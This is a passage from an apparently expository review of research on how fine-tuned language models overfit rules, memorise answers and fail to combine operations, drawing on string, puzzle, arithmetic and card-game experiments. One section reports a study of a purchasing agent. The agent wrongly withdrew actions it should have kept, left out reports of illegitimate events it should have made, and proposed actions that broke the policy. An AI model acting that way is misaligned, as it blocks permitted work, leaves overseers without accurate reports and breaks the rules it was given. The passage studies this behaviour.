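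Size and pretraining therefore don't protect a model from this failure. However, the fine-tuning used about 3 million examples of one narrow task (24,000 steps of 128 examples each), and the names F1 and F2 had no meaning outside that task. The result shows that intensive training on a few combinations can make a capable model insensitive to its instructions, but the same model might still succeed if asked in plain English to shift each letter by 13 places twice. The result is also weak evidence for the broader claim that written reasoning is a mirage.

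### Which combinations are enough

Training on three of the four pairs was not enough in that experiment, but other studies have found that transformers combine operations well. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trace much of this disagreement to the choice of training and test combinations. They trained small transformers on sequences of two to six operations. "Direct" models had to give the final string immediately, while "step-by-step" models wrote the string after each operation.

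Their first set of operations was six random letter substitutions, each replacing every letter with another according to a fixed table. They put 80 per cent of the sequences in the training data and tested the models on the rest. The direct models were 90 to 100 per cent accurate on new strings if they had practised the sequence, but scored exactly zero on new sequences of any length. The step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the new sequences.

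Written steps helped here but not in the four-letter experiment, apparently because these training pairs are varied enough that the model can fit them only by reading each operation's name. Six operations can form 30 ordered pairs without repeats, so a model trained on 80 per cent of them sees about 24. Each operation follows several different ones, so a rule like "after F1, do F2" no longer fits the data. The test pairs are still all missing from training, so a pair's absence does not by itself make the model fail on it.

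Direct models sometimes appear to combine operations too, which Pruthi and colleagues explain by composition equivalence. Two sequences of operations are equivalent if they turn the same input into the same output. For example, "keep only the vowels" and "sort alphabetically" give the same result in either order. Keeping the vowels in *cabe* gives *ae*, which is already in order. Sorting *cabe* first gives *abce*, and keeping the vowels then gives *ae*. A model trained on one order can answer questions about the other by treating both as a single familiar function. F1 and F2 are equivalent in the same way, so models could get the right answers with the wrong steps.

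Pruthi and colleagues used six ordinary string functions, including these two, and varied how many of the test sequences had an equivalent in the training data. None of the test sequences themselves appeared in training. The direct models got 0.4 per cent right when no test sequence had an equivalent, 10.0 per cent when half did, 44.9 per cent when 70 per cent did, and 78.2 per cent when all did. A pretrained model, Gemma-3-1B, showed the same trend after fine-tuning.

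The first of these figures depends on a very loose definition, which counts two sequences as equivalent if they agree on just 1 per cent of strings. With a threshold of 95 per cent, accuracy was 84 per cent on the split meant to share no equivalents with training, because many near-equivalents remained in the training data. But the loose definition groups 720 sequences into only 14 classes, and in at least some of these classes most sequences end with the same few operations. Withholding a whole class may therefore also withhold a way of ending a sequence, and the models could be failing for that reason instead.

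A cleaner test used the random substitutions again and added an operation that does nothing. Inserting it anywhere in a sequence of six substitutions doesn't change the result, so every sequence has seven equivalent versions. Accuracy again rose with the share of test sequences that had equivalents in training. The direct models needed at least four or five of the seven versions in training before they could handle the others.

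The second property is module coverage, which concerns where each operation appears. If "sort" never comes first in training but often does at test time, coverage is poor for that position. If "sort" never comes directly before "keep only the vowels", it is poor for that pair. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of training sequences with operation $i$ in position $j$, and $q_{ij}$ the same share at test time. For sequences of $k$ operations, the mismatch in positions is

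$$D = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_i q_{ij}\ln\frac{q_{ij}}{p_{ij}}$$

This is zero when the shares match. With one position and two operations split 90 to 10 in training and 50 to 50 at test time, it is 0.51. It is infinite if a test operation never appears in that position in training.

As the mismatch grew, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models also did badly on sequences much longer or shorter than those in training, which Pruthi and colleagues attribute mainly to operations appearing in unfamiliar positions and pairs. Equivalence also made the written steps less reliable. Step-by-step models often gave the right final answer after writing wrong intermediate strings when they used the string functions, which have many equivalents. Steps and final answers were right equally often with the random substitutions, which have no equivalents.

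Pruthi and colleagues also tested Llama3-8B on predicting the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Fine-tuning improved accuracy substantially if the training data included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly if it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference, so the model wasn't just linking names to outputs. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence explains the whole improvement, and the programs also varied in length, structure and the libraries they used.

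They conclude that a combination should count as new only if no training combination produces the same function. By that standard, some published successes at combining operations came from tests that were closer to in-distribution.

### Smaller written steps

A model could also write out the string after every second or third operation, which falls between answering directly and writing out every step. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that OOD accuracy was higher with finer written steps on several tasks made up of smaller ones. Models trained only on questions and answers were almost perfect on ID tests but failed badly on OOD tests, even with more than 10 million training examples. Models trained with written steps matched their performance with up to 80 per cent less data.

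Wang, Huang and colleagues' explanation is that written steps force a model to learn which parts of a calculation depend on which. The direct models' zero scores suggest another, simpler reason. A model that writes only every second string has to do two operations at once, so it is a direct model for each pair. With six operations, it needs to learn up to 30 pairs instead of six single steps, and it can't work out a missing pair from the others.

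Small steps are probably not enough, though. The models in the four-letter experiment wrote out every intermediate string and still applied the wrong operation, because they could mostly fit their training combinations without using the name of the requested operation.

### Practising operations alone or in combination

Reinforcement learning can also vary what a model practises. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills, which are single operations, from routing, the choice of which results each operation receives. In a three-step calculation, for example, the third step might use only the first step's output, or the outputs of the first two joined together. A model that can perform every operation could still apply one to the wrong string.

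Their tasks combine 24 string functions and 10 types of routing. All the models first went through SFT on correct worked solutions with three operations. Some then had 300 steps of RL, with a reward only for a correct final string. The test used new combinations of four operations, so it was OOD in length as well as in combination:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.8 |
| SFT, then RL on single operations | 14.8 |
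| SFT, then RL on combinations of three | 42.6 |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison, because both models had the same amount of RL. The model that practised combinations scored 27.8 points higher than the one that practised single operations. Some of this advantage may come from problem length, since the single-operation model trained on one-step problems during RL and was then tested on four-step problems.

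In another experiment, the test combinations were no longer than those in training. A model trained with SFT alone scored 83 per cent on familiar combinations of three operations and 22 per cent on new ones, and RL raised these scores to 98 and 55 per cent. The gain on new combinations can't be due to length, but it could partly be due to extra training, because Kong and colleagues did not report a model with an equal amount of additional SFT. Both scores on new combinations are far below those of the step-by-step models in the previous experiments, but those experiments used only six operations and simple chains.

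Kong and colleagues argue that SFT on one standard solution per problem leaves operations tied to the company they usually keep. Sampling many attempts breaks these ties. Suppose a useful step appears in a share $p$ of the model's attempts, raises the chance of success by $\Delta$, and the overall success rate is $s$. Among successful attempts, the share containing that step is higher by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\Delta}{s}$$

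If the step appears in 10 per cent of attempts, and attempts succeed 50 per cent of the time with it and 10 per cent without it, then $s$ is 14 per cent. The step appears in about 36 per cent of the successful attempts, so rewarding those makes it more common. RL has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces the step, so that $p$ is zero, or if the step makes no difference to success, as when every training question includes a birthplace.

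In the next experiments, RL left out a third of the functions, although the models had seen them in SFT. Accuracy fell on combinations that used the missing functions. Adding these functions back as single operations helped little with longer combinations, but adding combinations that contained them largely restored performance. The same happened when a type of routing was missing.

Accuracy on new combinations also depended on how much the SFT and RL data overlapped. It was highest when the two stages used entirely different combinations, and lowest when SFT had already covered everything in RL. But leaving four functions out of SFT lowered accuracy after RL from 55 to 36 per cent on new combinations of three operations, even though RL included every function. Kong and colleagues recommend using SFT to cover all the operations in combination, and RL to practise combinations that SFT did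 not cover. They tested this only on string problems, where a program can check every answer.

### When the rest of the trace becomes a shortcut

The rule "after F1, do F2" depends on the previous operation, which the second step should ignore. Yang and colleagues, who planted shortcuts in their models' written steps, explain such errors in general terms. A model that writes a chain of thought can read everything it has written so far, so any part of that text could supply a shortcut simpler than the intended rule.

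Their remedy is to hide the irrelevant text. To calculate `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit of each result, a recursive model opens a new context containing just `double(2)` and returns 4. It opens another for `square(4)` and returns 6, then adds 1 to get 7. The context for `square(4)` leaves out the larger expression and all earlier working. Yang and colleagues trained ordinary and recursive models with the same network design on the same calculations.

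The theory rests on several assumptions. The correct next token must depend only on the visible part of the text, which for a recursive model is the current subtask. The learner has to fit all the training data without error and choose the shortest rule that does so, and both kinds of model must measure the length of a rule in the same way. Write $\Pi(x)$ for the visible part of a full trace $x$, $\hat g$ for the shortest rule that reads only $\Pi(x)$ and fits the training data, and $\hat f$ for a rule that reads the full trace and also fits. The main result is that if

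$$|\hat f| < |\hat g|$$

where the bars stand for length, then there is a training trace $x$ for which

$$\hat f(\Pi(x)) \neq \hat f(x)$$

If reading the full trace makes a shorter rule possible, that rule must fail on at least one subtask from its own training data when the subtask appears alone. If it gave the same output on every training subtask with and without the surrounding text, it would also work as a rule for isolated subtasks, and $\hat g$ would not be the shortest such rule.

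According to a companion result, a rule that fits the training data and isolates each subtask by ignoring the surrounding text will be right on every subtask that appeared in training, whatever larger problem contains it. Neither result covers new subtasks.

Isolation offers little advantage on in-distribution (ID) questions. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer reading the full trace can imitate a recursive one with only a constant factor more parameters, so the guarantee on its ID error is nearly as good. In their experiments, recursive models needed fewer examples, but full-trace models caught up as the training set grew.

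The difference appeared on longer calculations. At between 1.25 and 1.5 times the training length, recursive models still got 99.3 per cent right, while ordinary models had fallen to 24.5 per cent. Beyond five times the training length, recursive models got 76.4 per cent right and ordinary models 9.7 per cent. The recursive models lost accuracy there because some subtasks were longer than any in training. In the tests with planted shortcuts, recursive models scored between 86.0 and 99.7 per cent when the shortcut stopped working, while ordinary models scored below 15 per cent. The recursive models couldn't see the text containing the shortcuts, so these tests confirm that isolation removes such cues but don't measure how often they arise naturally.

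Isolation might also fix the error on HUSP, though Zhao and colleagues did not try this. After the first step, the fresh context would contain only UHFC and F1, and the model was trained to apply F1 to many four-letter strings. The context would contain no sign of the earlier step, which F2 usually follows.

Yang and colleagues show that the shorter rule in their theorem can't exist if every training subtask also appears alone in the data. Training on isolated subtasks therefore seems to be an easier solution, but it only ensures that the model gets each subtask right in isolation. The model could still go wrong when different text surrounds the subtask, which may partly explain why practising single functions helped so little in the experiments by Kong and colleagues.

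Someone also has to decide where each subtask begins and what information it needs, which is easy for arithmetic expressions but harder for a question about a person's citizenship. Isolation can't remove a shortcut that uses only the subtask itself. For example, a model could learn "always start from the birthplace" just as easily in a fresh context, because that shortcut doesn't rely on any surrounding text.

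### Agents that withdraw too much

An agent that prepares purchase orders has to apply rules whose conditions can change before it finishes. Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, studied this in a simulated environment where each planned action depends on stated facts and permissions. A certificate might turn out to be invalid, or a manager might revoke a budget. The agent should withdraw the actions whose required facts or permissions no longer hold, leave the others alone, and resume a withdrawn action once the problem is fixed. The prompt contains the full policy, and a program computes the correct decision at each step.

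Abouzahra fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 3,000 procurement scenarios. In the original curriculum, no action had an alternative source of support, so the rule "withdraw any action that mentions a failed fact" could look right throughout the training data. But if an order needs only one of two certificates and one lapses, the order should go ahead, and this rule would cancel it. An enriched curriculum added cases with surviving alternatives, as well as permissions passed from one agent to another, only some of which lapse when the original permission does.

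Overall scores improved greatly with either curriculum. The fine-tuned models made the correct decision 77 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 45 to 63 per cent for three models without this training. They made 46 to 86 per cent of the necessary withdrawals, whereas the other models made at most 6 per cent.

The results for individual rules were much more mixed:

| Rule | Result after fine-tuning |
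|---|---|
| Keep an action that has alternative support | Original curriculum: 26 of 34 wrongly withdrawn. Enriched: 0 or 1 |
| Withdraw an action when the permission it depends on is revoked | Improved |
| Keep an action whose permission is independent | Worse |
| Scale back the last action of a forbidden combination | Less often than untuned 7B and 8B models |
| Report illegitimate events | All four fine-tuned models omitted reports they should have made |

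The first row closely resembles rule overfitting. The model trained on the original curriculum fitted its training data almost perfectly (final loss of about 0.000015), but cases with alternative support were out of distribution for it. Although its prompt contained the correct policy, it withdrew most of the actions it should have kept. The enriched models' training had covered alternative support, but not the structures of the test scenarios.

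Neither curriculum contained forbidden combinations, so the fourth row is out of distribution for all the fine-tuned models. The result suggests that training on some rules can make a model worse at following others. However, the comparison is with larger models, and a 3-billion-parameter model may have been worse at this before fine-tuning. The training answers did include event reports, so a lack of examples can't explain the last row.

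Abouzahra makes only cautious claims about causes. Each version of the training ran only once, so a different random seed might give different results. The enriched curriculum changed several things at once, and Abouzahra had already seen results from earlier evaluations while developing it. The models without this training also ran at lower numerical precision than the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference between them. Three versions of the enriched training used different system prompts, and Abouzahra does not conclude that any of them was better or that they were equivalent.

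Abouzahra also draws no conclusion about what happened inside the models. The unnecessary withdrawals are consistent with a shortcut based on whether an action mentions a failed fact, but behaviour alone can't show that the model used one. Similarly, a model that stops scaling back forbidden combinations may still know the rule. Better overall agreement did not make the agents safe, since one of the enriched models still proposed at least one action that broke the policy in 30 to 53 per cent of scenarios, depending on the test set.

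## Logic puzzles and altered arithmetic

A training loss close to zero, like that of Abouzahra's purchasing agent, means a model reproduces its training answers almost perfectly. It could have memorised each answer, learned a rule that produces them, or done both. Logic puzzles help researchers tell these possibilities apart, because a program can generate new puzzles, change one detail of an old puzzle and work out the new answer.

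### Knights, knaves and small changes

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Each person makes a statement, from which the solver has to work out who is which. In one puzzle from *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight.

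Suppose Oliver is a knave. Jacob can't be a knight, because his claim would be false with only one knight between them, and knights don't make false claims. He can't be a knave either, because his claim would be true with no knights, and knaves don't make true claims. So Oliver must be a knight, and his claim must be true, which makes Jacob a knave.

One rule covers every such puzzle. If $B_i$ means that person $i$ is a knight and $S_i$ is that person's statement, the solution is the assignment of roles that makes

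$$(B_1 \Leftrightarrow S_1) \wedge (B_2 \Leftrightarrow S_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (B_N \Leftrightarrow S_N)$$

true.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles with two to eight people, using a separate copy for each number of people and usually 1,000 puzzles. They trained some copies on the answers alone and others on both the answers and written steps, in which the solver assumes a role for one person at a time and backtracks after reaching a contradiction.

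The researchers then altered the training puzzles. Some alterations replaced one statement, or part of one, so that the answer changed. If Oliver instead claims that both he and Jacob are knights, Jacob becomes a knight. The argument about Oliver still holds because it used only Jacob's claim, but a model that repeats the stored answer wrongly calls Jacob a knave. Other alterations changed only the wording, such as the names or the order of the statements.

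Their memorisation score is

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR})$$

where Acc is the share of original puzzles the model solves, and CR is the share of those that it also solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles, and 450 of the 900 after alteration. Then Acc is 0.9, CR is 0.5 and the score is 0.45.

The fine-tuned models had memorised many of the puzzle answers. They scored about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles. Scores were generally higher for harder puzzles than for easy ones, and for changes to the logic than for changes to the wording.

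### Better on new puzzles too

The same models also improved on puzzles they had never seen. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved about 1 per cent of eight-person puzzles. After training on 10,000 of them with answers alone, it solved 52 per cent of new ones in an in-distribution (ID) test. An answer counts as correct only if all eight roles are right, so random guessing would succeed on average once in 256 attempts. There are about $10^{24}$ possible eight-person puzzles, so stored answers can't explain this result.

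The improvement carried over to puzzle sizes not seen in training. Llama trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles reached 87 per cent accuracy on three-person ones, up from near zero. Training on written steps usually worked even better. In one exception, GPT-4o-mini trained on solutions to eight-person puzzles sometimes got stuck on two-person ones, repeating that it had found no contradiction and never reaching a conclusion.

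GPT-4o-mini still improved when half of its training answers contained errors, but not when all of them did. Llama improved even when every answer contained errors, and Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the people whose roles were still correct. That explanation is doubtful. They flipped a randomly chosen number of roles in each answer, from one to all. If each number was equally likely, an average of 60 per cent of the roles in a five-person answer would be wrong. Llama may have learned something simpler, such as how to give a complete answer.

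The memorisation score can rise even while a model gets better at reasoning. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40 per cent of its training puzzles, and a fifth of those once they are altered. Its score is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Later it solves all of them, and half once they are altered, so its score rises to 0.5. Yet the share of puzzles it solves in both versions has grown from 8 to 50 per cent. Xie and colleagues found that as training went on, the score rose, but the model also became more likely to solve altered versions of the puzzles it had solved.

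### What a high score can mean

Even a model with no memory of its training puzzles would usually have a score above zero. If it solves any version of a puzzle with probability $q$, independently each time, its expected score is

$$q(1-q)$$

which is at most 0.25. A score of 0.5 is therefore good evidence of memorisation. But a model that has memorised every training answer, and solves altered puzzles with probability $q$, has an expected score of $1-q$. A score of 0.5 is then what one would expect from a model that can solve half of all new puzzles by reasoning.

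A high score does not establish rule overfitting either. The altered puzzles need the same rule as the originals, so a model that fails on them has not applied a rule where it doesn't hold. The score also counts all wrong answers the same way, whether the model recalled the old answer, made a logical error or used a shortcut that works only on some puzzles. Xie and colleagues leave open whether their models had learned such shortcuts.

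Testing for rule overfitting requires changing a problem so that the old method no longer works, as Huang and colleagues did in their harder alterations. In one of their problems, ten people sit around a table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker must therefore have the middle seat, so the answer is a third of 1/12, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In about 30 per cent of its mistakes, it reduced the new condition to the old one and followed the original solution.

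In one test with Knights and Knaves puzzles, Xie and colleagues swapped the roles, so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's memorisation score was about 0.8. This could be rule overfitting, since knights were truthful in every fine-tuning puzzle, but Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associated knights with honesty before fine-tuning. The models may also have simply recalled the original answers, which are wrong about every person after the swap because the same people tell the truth but have the opposite labels.

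The wrong answers could help distinguish these explanations. With the roles swapped, the Oliver and Jacob puzzle has no consistent solution under the old rule. A model that reasoned by that rule would reach a contradiction, whereas one that relied on memory would give the old answer.

The same problem arises with well-known puzzles. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 such puzzles, keeping the structure of the reasoning but changing the solution. Models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variants. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models misapply a rule, because it uses questions that look like riddles but have literal answers. All nine models tested were less accurate on these than on real riddles and tended to look for inventive answers where none were needed.

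Memorisation explains some of that failure too. Each step up in how well a model had memorised a riddle multiplied its odds of solving the riddle by 1.43 and its odds of solving the matching look-alike by 0.76. One step would take a model from an even chance on both to 59 per cent on the riddle and 43 per cent on the look-alike.

Knights and Knaves puzzles are no longer hard for the best models. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Logic-RL* that OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, averaged 94 per cent on puzzles with two to eight people. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. Its average rose from 19 to 89 per cent, and it solved 67 per cent of the eight-person puzzles, which were larger than any in training. The memorisation score rose quickly when they used SFT instead, but barely rose with RL.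 They take this as a sign that models memorise under SFT and generalise under RL.

### A wrong sum stored on top of addition

*Reason to Rote* looks inside small transformers to study how a model combines memorised answers with a general rule, which puzzle scores can't show. The models trained on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers. They memorised the wrong answers but could still add. One wrong example was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, where the right answer is 7564. No rule of addition gives 6108, so a model can fit that example only by memorising it.

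The network first learned to add. By step 4,000 it gave the right answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. It began to switch to the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

The researchers then read the first digit of the answer from the network's hidden states. On mislabelled sums, they found the correct digit about half the time and the memorised digit about a tenth of the time one layer before the end. At the last layer, the memorised digit had almost always replaced the correct one. The network was still doing the addition and then overriding the result. When the researchers restored the neuron activity from before memorisation began, most of the memorised wrong answers disappeared, and accuracy on new sums did not fall.

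A model can therefore memorise examples and still learn their rule, and memorisation may even use that rule. However, these networks were very small and their training data had few wrong labels. With enough wrong labels, generalisation eventually collapses.

### Too many passes through the data

Memorisation can do harm that an ordinary accuracy test misses. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, tracked the perplexity of reference solutions to test questions. For a solution $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, perplexity is

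$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log P(y \mid x)\right)$$

Ruan and colleagues use the term "over-memorisation" for cases where test perplexity rises but test accuracy stays about the same. A perplexity of 16 means that the model gives the reference tokens a typical probability of 1 in 16.

They attribute this to the loss that SFT minimises. Each update raises the probability of the reference token and lowers that of every alternative. If a problem has two valid solutions and the training data shows only one, the model becomes less likely to produce the other. Accuracy doesn't fall, because the model can still reach the right answer with the solution it was trained on.

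A low learning rate delayed this but did not prevent it. After 20 epochs (passes through the data) at a low rate, perplexity reached 16 and accuracy was still above 70 per cent. Updating all the weights made it worse than updating a small set of added ones, and among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the larger ones were more prone to it. It appeared with both 5,000 and 100,000 training examples.

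For a closer comparison, they took two checkpoints of LLaMA-3.1-8B from the same training run on 100,000 mathematics questions, one after 3 epochs and one after 10. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that supplied some of the training data, the later checkpoint was slightly more accurate, although its perplexity was 4.5 times as high. When the researchers added a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together," the later checkpoint did worse, averaging 72.4 per cent accuracy across four such openings, compared with 74.1 for the earlier one.

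On six other mathematics and science tests, which Ruan and colleagues treat as OOD, the average fell from 60.2 to 58.1 per cent. Nearly half of the drop came from MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test on which accuracy fell from 17.9 to 12.0 per cent. Without that test, the average fell by 1.2 points. Random guessing among MMLU-STEM's four options would score 25 per cent, so the models probably often failed to choose an option.

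The simplest remedy is to stop training after one to four epochs. Ruan and colleagues also tried averaging the weights of the early and late checkpoints, and using a new loss that multiplies each token's contribution by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 95 per cent then counts for a twentieth of its usual loss, so training concentrates on what the model has not yet learned.

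| Training | GSM8K, ID (%) | OOD average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, 3 epochs | 75.6 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary loss, 10 epochs | 76.4 | 58.1 |
| Ordinary loss, both checkpoints averaged | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Reweighted loss, 10 epochs | 76.4 | 60.9 |
| Reweighted loss, both checkpoints averaged | 77.1 | 62.5 |

The differences are small but mostly in the same direction. Like a model that always starts from the birthplace, an over-memorised model keeps using one path. But Ruan and colleagues did not test whether it still does so when that path leads to a wrong answer. Many of the OOD questions probably need the same methods as the training questions, so the lower scores could reflect unfamiliar wording or formats.

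### False arithmetic in word problems

In *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught models rules that contradict ordinary arithmetic, so the answers could not have come from pretraining. They then tested how widely the models applied these rules. The training data, about 3,000 examples in the simpler cases, contained only bare expressions, written in symbols or in words such as "plus". The test used stories about cows and potatoes, so its form was out of distribution. The models had to answer immediately, because writing out an expression first would have given them text resembling the training data.

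In the first set of experiments, the digits had different meanings. Under one scheme, 2 stands for 1, 3 for 2, and so on up to 9 for 8, while 1 stands for 9 and 0 stays the same. The training data then contains 33 × 4 = 77, which is 22 × 3 = 66 in ordinary digits. If a chef divides 35 potatoes among 23 dishes, each dish gets 3, because in ordinary digits this is 24 ÷ 12 = 2. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters scored over 90 per cent on new expressions and generally over 80 per cent on word problems.

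Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models turn a story into an abstract calculation before solving it. They also raise a less impressive explanation, that a model might translate the numbers in the story, do ordinary arithmetic and translate the result back, whatever the operation. That seems quite plausible, because the digit scheme requires exactly this translation and leaves arithmetic itself unchanged. The model still has to work out from the story that it should divide, but it probably had that skill before the fine-tuning.

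Their second set of experiments makes a simple mapping between numbers less likely. They redefined addition as

$$a \oplus b = a + b + k$$

and subtraction, to match, as $a - b - k$. With $k = 3$, a farmer who has 4 cows and buys 6 more ends up with 13, and one who has 10 and sells 4 is left with 3. The model now has to add 3 to the ordinary answer in one story and subtract 3 in the other, so translating digits is not enough. The models again applied the new rules to word problems. They could still have learned a small correction for each operation, on top of ordinary arithmetic.

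No fixed correction works for a rule such as $a^2 + b$, which turns 4 and 6 into 22. With this rule, Llama-3.1-8B was 20 percentage points less accurate on word problems than on expressions, and Llama-3.2-3B was 62 points less accurate. Taken together, the experiments suggest that at least the larger model learned a rule it could use outside the training format, rather than a mapping between numbers. However, Chen and colleagues changed only one operation at a time in these harder cases, so the model didn't have to choose between altered operations.

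Models don't always generalize false rules so easily. *MatheMagic* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on several kinds of altered mathematics, and the model did well on its training data but largely failed on new questions. The exception was one very simple rule that applied everywhere. Training on it raised accuracy by 55.1 per cent on new questions and 46.8 per cent on the training data. Chen and colleagues trained on one consistent set of rules at a time, which may have made their rules easier to learn.

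They also found that models can fit the same expressions without applying the rule to word problems. When they froze the later layers of the 32-layer model Phi-3 and trained only the earlier ones, accuracy hardly changed on expressions but fell steeply on word problems. With 27 layers frozen, the gap between the two reached 80 points. "Add 3 to every sum" and "add 3 to sums written as bare expressions" fit the training data equally well, much like the two policies for Ana's citizenship.

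Whether 13 cows counts as a success depends on what the trainer wanted. Chen and colleagues mark it as correct because they were testing whether a rule would transfer. Someone who wanted the new addition only for a puzzle book would see the same answer as rule overfitting. The behaviour could have the same cause in both cases, since the model has learned a general rule and nothing in its training shows where the rule stops applying. A prompt could set that limit by stating that ordinary arithmetic applies to the farmer's cows. If the model still answered 13, it would be applying the false rule despite an explicit instruction.

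## Card games and box puzzles whose rules change at test time

In 2025, two teams used a card game, street navigation and a box-pushing puzzle to test whether fine-tuned models would follow a new rule. Every prompt stated the rule in force, so the models did not have to infer it. After enough supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a single rule, most of the models no longer used the rule in the prompt. The teams disagreed about whether SFT itself or its training data caused the failure.

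### Face cards and compass directions

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that takes text and images, to play a card game. The model has to write a formula that equals 24, using the value of each of four cards once. The prompt always stated during training that J, Q and K all count as 10, but in the OOD test it stated that they count as 11, 12 and 13. In a second task, the model follows written directions through New York one step at a time. It learned to name each turn by compass direction, and the OOD test asked for "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right" instead.

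All the models started with some SFT on the old rule. Chu and colleagues then gave one copy more SFT and another copy RL, using the same amount of computation for each. These are the scores under the new rules:

| Task | Before (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
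| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

A hand of cards counts as solved if any of up to five attempts succeeds, and a checking program reports each failure to the model before the next attempt. The navigation scores are for single steps.

Text navigation is the clearest case of overfitting here, because the new rule doesn't make the task harder. One instruction reads "turn right to face northwest", so the prompt contains both the old answer, "northwest", and the new one, "right", and the model only has to choose between them. But the score of 1.3 per cent probably makes the failure look worse than it was. Moving forward and stopping have the same names under both rules, so a model that kept using compass directions should still get those steps right. It may rarely have reached them, because repeated errors end a route and all the routes that Chu and colleagues print begin with a turn.

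The card game results are harder to interpret. Numbers above 10 never came up in training, so the test changes the arithmetic as well as the rule. In the printed test prompts, the task description gives the new card values, but the answer template still counts J, Q and K as 10. If the real test used the same text, a model could lose marks for following the template. RL's gain also varied with the number of attempts, from 0.48 points with one to 5.99 with ten. The results are therefore stronger evidence that SFT removed an ability the model already had than that RL taught it something new.

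RL made no progress without initial SFT, because the base model wrote long, rambling replies that the program couldn't score. RL also couldn't restore the accuracy lost after too much SFT. For example, an overtrained model still answered "northwest" when it could choose only left and right turns. Its RL practice had used compass directions, where "northwest" was correct, so the reward never penalised that answer.

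### Scoring new prompts by the old rule

Lin and colleagues repeated the card game with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. They also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The training puzzles had one box on a six-by-six grid, and the moves were up, down, left and right. In the OOD tests, the moves had new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4 or arbitrary symbols, and the prompt defined each name. In some OOD tests of the card game, J, Q and K all counted as 5, which kept the numbers small.

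The researchers first trained the models on answers alone. Accuracy under the new rules usually rose briefly, then collapsed almost to zero. To find out why, they checked whether the wrong answers followed the old rule.

Suppose the hand is J, 10, 4 and 4. If J counts as 10, one solution is

$$(10 \times 10 - 4) \div 4 = 24$$

If J counts as 5, that formula is illegal, because the hand now has only one 10. A correct solution is

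$$(10 - 5) \times 4 + 4 = 24$$

The decisive test showed the models a new rule but scored their answers by the old one. If the prompt makes J worth 5, the first formula counts as right and the second as wrong. A model that still uses the old rule should do as well as it did in training, while a model that has become bad at arithmetic should fail under either scoring.

| Model and task | Trained rule (%) | New rule (%) | New prompt, scored by the old rule (%) |
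|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, card game | 71 | 0 | 68 |
| Qwen, card game | 61 | 23 | 1 |
| Llama, box puzzle | 92 | 0 | 90 |
| Qwen, box puzzle | 98 | 0 | 93 |

In this table, the new rule either counts face cards as 5 or uses numbers as the names of moves. In three of the four rows, the model's answers, when scored by the old rule, were almost as good as its answers on the ID test, which suggests that it could still play the game but was following the old rule.

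Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the models used the permitted move names or the stated card values, whether or not they solved the problem. The models often followed new rules in this way early in training, but did so less as training went on.

Qwen's card-game result is the exception. The share of hands it solved fell from 61 per cent to 23 per cent under the new rule, but it solved only 1 per cent by the old rule. It therefore rarely fell back on the old card values, and doing so can't explain most of the drop. It applied the new values only some of the time, and the unfamiliar combinations of numbers may also have been harder for it, since it had to produce a formula without writing out any steps.

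### Why a constant rule is easy to ignore

If J, Q and K are worth 10 in every training prompt, a model can predict every answer from the cards alone. Lin and colleagues call such prompts frozen and argue that models learn to attend only to the parts of a prompt that vary.

Information theory gives the exact cost of disregarding the rule. Let $Q$ be the hand of cards, $C$ the stated rule and $Y$ the reference answer. The lowest average loss open to a model that ignores $C$ is higher than the lowest open to a model that reads it by

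$$I(Y; C \mid Q)$$

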